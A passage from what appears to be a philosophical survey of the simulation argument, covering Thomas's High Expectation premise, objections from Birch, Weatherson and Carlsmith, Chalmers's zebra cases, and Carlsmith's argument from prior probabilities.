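Thomas develops this idea into an argument that we are much more likely to be simulated than not, and presents it as immune to Birch's worry. He thinks the usual argument fails because it needs the premise that simulated people greatly outnumber unsimulated ones, which he calls High Ratio, and a person who may be simulated has little evidence for this. He replaces it with High Expectation, the premise that, supposing I am not simulated, the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people in my reference class is high. The reference class is the group within which one counts simulated and unsimulated people, and Thomas takes it to be people living on minor variants of twenty-first-century Earth.

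High Expectation uses the evidence about computers only on the supposition that one lives in ground-level reality, where that evidence is informative. It also does not require simulations to be likely. An expected ratio is an average of the possible ratios, weighted by their probabilities, so a small chance of an enormous ratio can make it high. Thomas proves that:

odds of being simulated ≥ expected ratio, given that one is not simulated

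The proof relies on a principle similar to BIP. If all a person knows is that she belongs to the class and that its ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is r, the odds that she is simulated should be r to 1. Applying the result to a real person also requires the rest of her evidence to be more or less irrelevant.

Thomas illustrates the proof with two possibilities. Supposing that she is not simulated, a person gives a probability of 0.9 to there being no simulated people in her class, and 0.1 to there being 100 for every unsimulated one. The expected ratio is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. Now compare three situations:

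- No simulated people exist, and she is unsimulated. This is nine times as likely as the next situation, by her own probabilities.
- Simulated people exist, and she is unsimulated.
- Simulated people exist, and she is one of them. This is 100 times as likely as the previous situation, because of the ratio.

The three possibilities are in the ratio 9 to 1 to 100, so the odds that she is simulated are 100 to 10, or ten to one. The odds are "at least" ten to one because she might also be simulated in a world whose ground level is nothing like what she supposes.

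This last feature protects the argument from Birch's objection. Misleading simulations were a problem for Bostrom because they deprived a simulated person of evidence for H3. For Thomas, they are further ways of being simulated, so they can only raise the odds that we are. The altered DNA case works in the same way. If a person who hears "60%" is not a carrier, the figure is true and the ratio of carriers to non-carriers in the class of people who hear it is 30 to 40, or 0.75. The actual odds that she is a carrier are 40 to 40, or 1, because ten more carriers hear a false figure.

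Carlsmith objects that Thomas accepts the lesson of the simulation argument but then fails to apply it. The lesson is that "simulated people exist and I am not one" must be far less likely than "simulated people exist and I am one", but it leaves open how either compares with "no simulated people exist". Thomas keeps "simulated people exist and I am not one" and "no simulated people exist" in the ratio that ordinary forecasts suggest, here one to nine, and so must have a huge credence in being simulated. Carlsmith would rather lower the credence in "simulated people exist and I am not one" and leave the credence in "no simulated people exist" nearly unchanged.

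The disagreement comes down to what the forecast of 0.1 means. It could be a probability on the supposition that one is unsimulated, as Thomas has it. Or it could be a probability that simulated people exist at all, which one then divides among everyone in that world, 100 parts to the simulated and one to the unsimulated:

| | 0.1 supposes that she is unsimulated | 0.1 does not suppose this |
|---|---|---|
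| No simulated people exist | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| They exist, and she is not one | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| They exist, and she is one | 0.91 | 0.099 |

Thomas's inequality holds in both columns. In the right-hand column, though, the expected ratio given that she is unsimulated is only about 0.11, so High Expectation is false. The ratio is that low because being unsimulated would be strong evidence against a world where only one person in 101 is unsimulated. Forecasters normally assume that they are unsimulated, which favours Thomas's reading. But they do so without considering how unusual that would make them if simulations became common, whereas someone who has followed the simulation argument has considered it.

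Carlsmith's worry is greatest where the evidence against simulations is overwhelming. Suppose the best forecasters, taking themselves to be unsimulated, think there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that humanity will create a trillion trillion simulated people for each unsimulated one. The expected ratio is still a trillion, so by Thomas's argument they should be virtually certain that they are simulated. Carlsmith admits that the alternative is presumptuous too, because anyone who supposes that she is unsimulated must then be almost sure that humanity will never run many simulations, however easy engineers expect it to be. He finds this less presumptuous than it would be for the forecasters to be certain that they are simulated.

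## Which evidence about ourselves may the argument set aside?

Anyone who applies a version of the simulation argument has to count the simulated and unsimulated people in some group she belongs to, then assume that everything else she knows about herself is roughly neutral evidence about SIM. Birch objects to combining this assumption with trust in physics. Weatherson (2003), in *Are You a Sim?*, objects to the assumption itself and grants Bostrom almost everything else. He expects simulated people to far outnumber unsimulated people, but still thinks a person could reasonably be very confident that she is unsimulated.

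### Do simulated people have the same evidence as everyone else?

On the most promising of the four readings Weatherson considers, BIP rests on two premises. The first is that before a person has any evidence about herself, her credence in SIM, given that a fraction x of observers are simulated, should be x. The second is that all her evidence is probabilistically independent of SIM, so taking it into account doesn't change her credence. Weatherson finds the first premise reasonable but sees no reason to believe the second.

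One of Weatherson's doubts is that evidence may include more than experience. Someone who sees a dagger and someone who hallucinates one may have the same experience, but according to externalists about evidence, only the first has the dagger itself as evidence. A simulated person is like the one who hallucinates. Her evidence can differ from an unsimulated person's even if she cannot tell, since people do not always know what their evidence is. Weatherson adds that the problem also arises on Quine's view that evidence consists of the stimulation of our sense organs, since a simulated person has no eyes to stimulate. If either view is right, an unsimulated person has evidence that rules out SIM, and Impoverished Evidence is false of her.

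Another doubt does not depend on any theory of evidence. A person may know of no connection between her experiences and SIM without knowing that there is none. Weatherson illustrates this with an invented category, the "suman", defined using some rare experience, such as stubbing one's toe in a rocking chair while drinking vodka and thinking about Bostrom's argument. A suman is either an unsimulated person who has had this experience or a simulated person who has not.

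Suppose there are 10,000 people, 9,000 of them simulated, and one in a thousand of each kind has had the experience. Then 90% of people are simulated, and 8,992 people, or about 90%, are sumans. Consider a woman who has had the experience. If she treats it as neutral on SIM, her credence that she is simulated should be 0.9. If she treats it as neutral on whether she is a suman, her credence that she is a suman should be about 0.9. But a suman who has had the experience is unsimulated, so her credence that she is unsimulated should then also be about 0.9. She cannot treat the experience as neutral on both, and her ignorance alone gives her no reason to choose one over the other.

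"Simulated" is admittedly a more natural category than "suman". Weatherson thinks this makes things worse for Bostrom, because ordinary evidence should affect our beliefs about natural categories more than our beliefs about contrived ones.

Bostrom replied in 2005 in an article called *The Simulation Argument*. Carlsmith quotes the main passage in his Oxford thesis, *A Stranger Priority?* (2022). Bostrom argues that if nearly everyone is simulated, then "illusions are ubiquitous", and no reasonable externalist would say that a person's perception of her two hands gives her strong reason to think the hands are unsimulated. He thinks she should distrust her senses only about a "narrowly circumscribed" set of facts, namely how she is physically implemented.

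This is a good answer to Weatherson, who grants that nearly everyone is simulated, but it is less effective against Birch, who denies that we can limit the doubt so narrowly.

### Real desks and hologram zebras

In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers gives two replies to Weatherson. The first is that the objects in a simulation are real, so a simulated person really does see a desk and have hands, although the desk and hands are digital. The belief that one has hands would then be true for simulated and unsimulated people alike, so it would favour neither hypothesis. Chalmers does not rely on this reply, because an opponent could reject his theory of virtual objects.

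Even if that theory is right, it covers only some of the evidence. Birch's example was the belief that one has physically real hands, which is false for a simulated person even if her digital hands are real. In *Illusory world skepticism*, Schneider imagines a superintelligent AI called Pandora that deliberately deceives the inhabitants of its simulation by giving their world fictional laws and a fake history. The inhabitants might be right that they have hands but badly wrong about physics outside the simulation, which Bostrom's argument depends on.

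Chalmers puts more weight on his second reply. He imagines a woman who knows that nine out of ten apparent zebras in zoos are holograms, and who happens to be looking at a real one. She should clearly be 90% confident that she is looking at a hologram. An externalist might say that the zebra itself is part of her evidence, but what she knows about zoos defeats that evidence. Chalmers then supposes that in nine countries out of ten all apparent zebras are holograms, and finally that in nine worlds out of ten all apparent tables are simulated. In each case the observer should again be 90% confident that she is looking at a hologram or a simulated table.

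Most externalists can accept this, since they allow other evidence to defeat perceptual evidence. Chalmers mentions Maria Lasonen-Aarnio as an exception. On her view, the woman might still know that she is seeing a zebra, but believing it would be unreasonable.

The zebra case works because the woman has a trustworthy source for her statistic. She could have read it in a newspaper, and holograms in zoos do not affect what newspapers print. Nobody has such a source for the fraction of people who are simulated. To make the zoo more like our situation, suppose she can learn the statistic only from a notice inside the zoo. Suppose also that wherever the zebras are holograms, the people who project them write the notices. If her zebra is a hologram, she has no reason to trust the notice.

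Another of Chalmers's cases already has this problem. A reliable authority tells a man that half of all people have just received a drug that makes them hallucinate a normal-seeming environment. Chalmers says the man should be only 50% confident that he is really seeing a cat. But if the announcement came after the drug took effect, the man may have hallucinated the authority too.

So the zebra case supports BIP against Weatherson, because BIP concerns only what a person should believe supposing that the statistic is true. Birch questions whether she could learn the statistic, and the zebra case does not show how she could.

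### Which people should be in the reference class?

Thomas does not need the statistic, since his premise High Expectation concerns only what a person should expect if she is unsimulated. But he still has to deal with the rest of her evidence, and he does so by requiring the reference class to be admissible. This means that once she knows she belongs to the class, her remaining evidence changes neither of two things:

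- the odds that she is simulated;
- the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people in the class, supposing that she is unsimulated.

These conditions need only hold approximately, but they still create a trade-off. If the class contains only people who share all of a person's evidence, it is trivially admissible, because she has no other evidence to set aside. But few simulated people, if any, will belong to it, and the expected ratio will be low. If the class contains most people who have ever lived, the expected ratio may be enormous, but she knows much more about herself than her membership in the class, and it is hard to say whether that additional evidence is neutral.

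Thomas's main example is the claim that the universe is more than ten billion years old and mostly lifeless. Simulators would find it easier to simulate a small inhabited region and make the rest only appear to exist, so most simulated worlds are probably not vast and mostly lifeless. If the class includes only people whose universe fits the claim, it will have few simulated members. If it also includes people whose universe doesn't fit the claim, then a person who knows that hers does has strong evidence, beyond her membership of the class, that she is not simulated.

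Thomas tentatively suggests three ways out:

- Evidence might consist only of how things appear. The class can then include everyone whose universe appears vast and lifeless, and simulators can easily create such people.
- Evidence might include everything a person knows, but she might not know that her universe is vast and lifeless. By Thomas's argument, most of the people to whom it appears so are probably simulated, and this could prevent her from knowing that it is so. Thomas calls this defensible but admits that he has no compelling argument for it.
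- She might be in a position to know it, and yet it might be more reasonable for her to give up the belief, since the appearances on the whole suggest that she is simulated.

All three require her to doubt a well-supported part of astronomy, but the doubt is not selective in Birch's sense. She trusts both the astronomy and the physics of computing on the supposition that she is unsimulated, and Thomas's argument does not require her to trust either without that supposition.

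The argument can also survive if the remaining evidence counts heavily against our being simulated. Carlsmith imagines someone who starts with odds of a billion to one that she is simulated, but whose life is so boring that her experiences are a million times more likely if she is unsimulated. The odds that she is simulated are still a thousand to one. But he also points out that very strong evidence is common. Someone can tell which block she lives on from what she sees around her, even though very few of the world's 7.7 billion people live there.

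New discoveries could also be relevant evidence. Bostrom has claimed that finding a secret laboratory running vast numbers of simulations should make us confident that we are simulated. Thomas disagrees, because most simulations probably do not contain many simulations of their own. In one of his examples, the ground-level world runs 100 simulations, and each of these runs 100 more, which run none. If all the worlds have equal populations, the odds that a person is simulated are 10,100 to one. But only the ground-level world and the first 100 simulations run simulations, so if she knows this arrangement and finds the laboratory, the odds fall to 100 to one.

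### The bookshelf and the speckles of light

Carlsmith, who credits Birch with a similar point, shows that the problem extends far beyond bodies and astronomy. In one of his cases, a woman wakes in a white room with the number 3 on her hand. A sign says that there are nine simulated people and one unsimulated person in rooms like hers, and that each has a different number, drawn from a hat. If she believes the sign, her credence that she is simulated should be 0.9, because she was equally likely to get a 3 whether or not she is simulated. Suppose instead that the sign says the simulated people are all squids with tentacles and the unsimulated one is human. Then she can look at her hands and conclude that she is unsimulated.

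Carlsmith argues that the scientific picture Bostrom relies on puts us closer to the second room, although our situation initially looks more like the first. He imagines a trustworthy world government announcing that it will one day run a billion ancestor simulations, but that the records will be incomplete, so nobody in the simulations will have the same books on their shelves as the listener. If she believes the whole announcement, she can tell by looking at her bookshelf that she is not simulated.

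Concluding this from a bookshelf seems like cheating, but if she doubts what the government says about her books, it is unclear why she should believe what it says about the number of simulations. It also tells her that the stars she sees are real, whereas the simulations Bostrom describes would save computing power by faking them. Carlsmith therefore states Parity more broadly than Birch does, as the view that some claims that count against SIM are at least as well supported as Bostrom's claims about computing power.

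This makes the charge of selective scepticism harder to answer. Bostrom could respond to Birch's example of the hands by saying that a simulation hides only one kind of fact, what a person is made of. But the woman can see her bookshelf, and she may be right about which books are on it. She has to doubt instead that no simulated person has the same books. Any difference between her and the simulated people she believes in would raise the same problem, so the argument needs a general rule for which differences to ignore.

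The case of Bob suggests one possible rule, that we may set aside some evidence and keep the rest if our reason for doubt applies only to what we set aside. Bob admits on his sign that he lies to the squids about who is what. Because he admits to lying only about that, his human reader has some reason to doubt what he says about squids and still believe his numbers. In another version, he admits that he also lies to simulated people about how many of them there are. She can then no longer rely on the numbers unless she already assumes that she is unsimulated. If Birch is right that simulators need not be truthful about physics, our situation is like this second version.

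Carlsmith does not conclude that the bookshelf proves anything. He imagines a scientist who is about to press a button that will create a billion simulated people with exactly her present experiences. Like Elga's Dr. Evil, she should worry that she is already one of the duplicates. Suppose the scanner has a slight fault and cannot reproduce the random speckles of light in her visual field. She could argue that she is unsimulated because she saw a particular speckle that no simulated person will see. Then a student tells her in a note that the scanner now copies the speckles too. It would be strange if this took her from near certainty that she is unsimulated to near certainty that she is simulated.

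Carlsmith thinks that if the speckles make no difference, the books probably make none either. Birch could agree about the speckles, because the scientist and her imperfect copies have equally reliable evidence about computers, and this meets his condition for reasonable selective scepticism.

### Carlsmith's argument from prior probabilities

Carlsmith prefers a version of the argument that does not assume Bostrom's claims about computing power are likely to be true. It starts with a person's priors, the credences she could reasonably have before seeing any evidence. Suppose there is one unsimulated Earth and nine simulated ones, and that a certain bookshelf is on exactly one of them. Nothing about the books indicates whether their owner is simulated, so before making any observations, she should consider the bookshelf equally likely to be on any of the ten Earths.

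When she later finds the bookshelf in her own room, she learns nothing that favours one possibility over another, because all ten include someone who sees those books. If her credence that she is on the unsimulated Earth in a world like this is 0.05, her credence that she is on one of the nine simulated ones must be 0.45. With a billion simulated Earths, her credence that she is on the unsimulated one must be tiny.

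This gives Weatherson the positive reason for neutrality he asked for. The woman treats her books as neutral because she has judged them equally likely to turn up on any of the ten Earths, not because she knows of no connection between them and SIM. This also explains why she may doubt the claim that no simulated person has her books. The claim is true in only one of the ten possibilities, and she has no evidence that favours it.

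The conclusion is weaker than Bostrom's, however. It rules out only a substantial credence that most people like her are simulated and she is not, and Carlsmith is unsure how she should adjust her other credences to avoid this. Suppose she starts out nearly certain that she is unsimulated, but with a credence of 0.2 that most people like her are simulated. He considers several adjustments:

- She could raise her credence in SIM to 0.2. Her credence that the stars are real might then fall to about 0.8, while her credence in Bostrom's claims about computing stays at 0.99. This brings back the selective scepticism that Birch objected to.
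- She could decide that simulated people will not be numerous after all. Carlsmith finds this dogmatic, like the scientist deciding that her button must be broken.
- She could also take seriously the possibility that she is simulated and wrong about computing. In his example, her credence in SIM rises to 0.36 and her credence in the claims about computing falls to 0.8.

Carlsmith also grants that an externalist could agree that a person's experiences are equally likely on every Earth but deny that her evidence is equally likely. He also finds it hard to say which possible worlds are similar enough in structure to warrant similar priors.

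Treating possibilities as equally likely can give conflicting answers, depending on how they are described. In a standard puzzle, a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot long. If every length is equally likely, the chance that a cube's side is at most half a foot is 1/2. If every face area is equally likely, the chance is 1/4, and if every volume is equally likely, it is 1/8. Carlsmith's argument is more vulnerable to such puzzles than BIP because it compares different worlds.

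The argument may also prove too much. Suppose the government announces that it will simulate only squid-people, who will expect to simulate some other animal. A human who hears this could seemingly conclude from being human that she is not simulated. But before any evidence, a world where humans simulate squid-people is no more likely than one where some other animal simulates humans who expect to simulate squid-people. Carlsmith's best guess is that if the argument works for the bookshelf, it works here too, though he would welcome a reason to treat the cases differently. He is less sure about a case where the government plans to put a small label in every simulated person's visual field identifying her as simulated, and the listener sees no label.

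He also worries that very large numbers could outweigh any evidence. However unlikely simulations seem, we can imagine a world where someone simulates so many people with our experiences that nearly everyone who has them is simulated. Comparing only worlds with the same number of observers would guard against this, but a simulated person may be wrong about the number of observers. Carlsmith asks what we should think if we could run a million simulations and planned to make the people in each believe that they could run only a thousand. Our own simulators might have misled us in the same way while running a billion, and we cannot judge how likely that is by comparing only worlds with equal numbers of observers.
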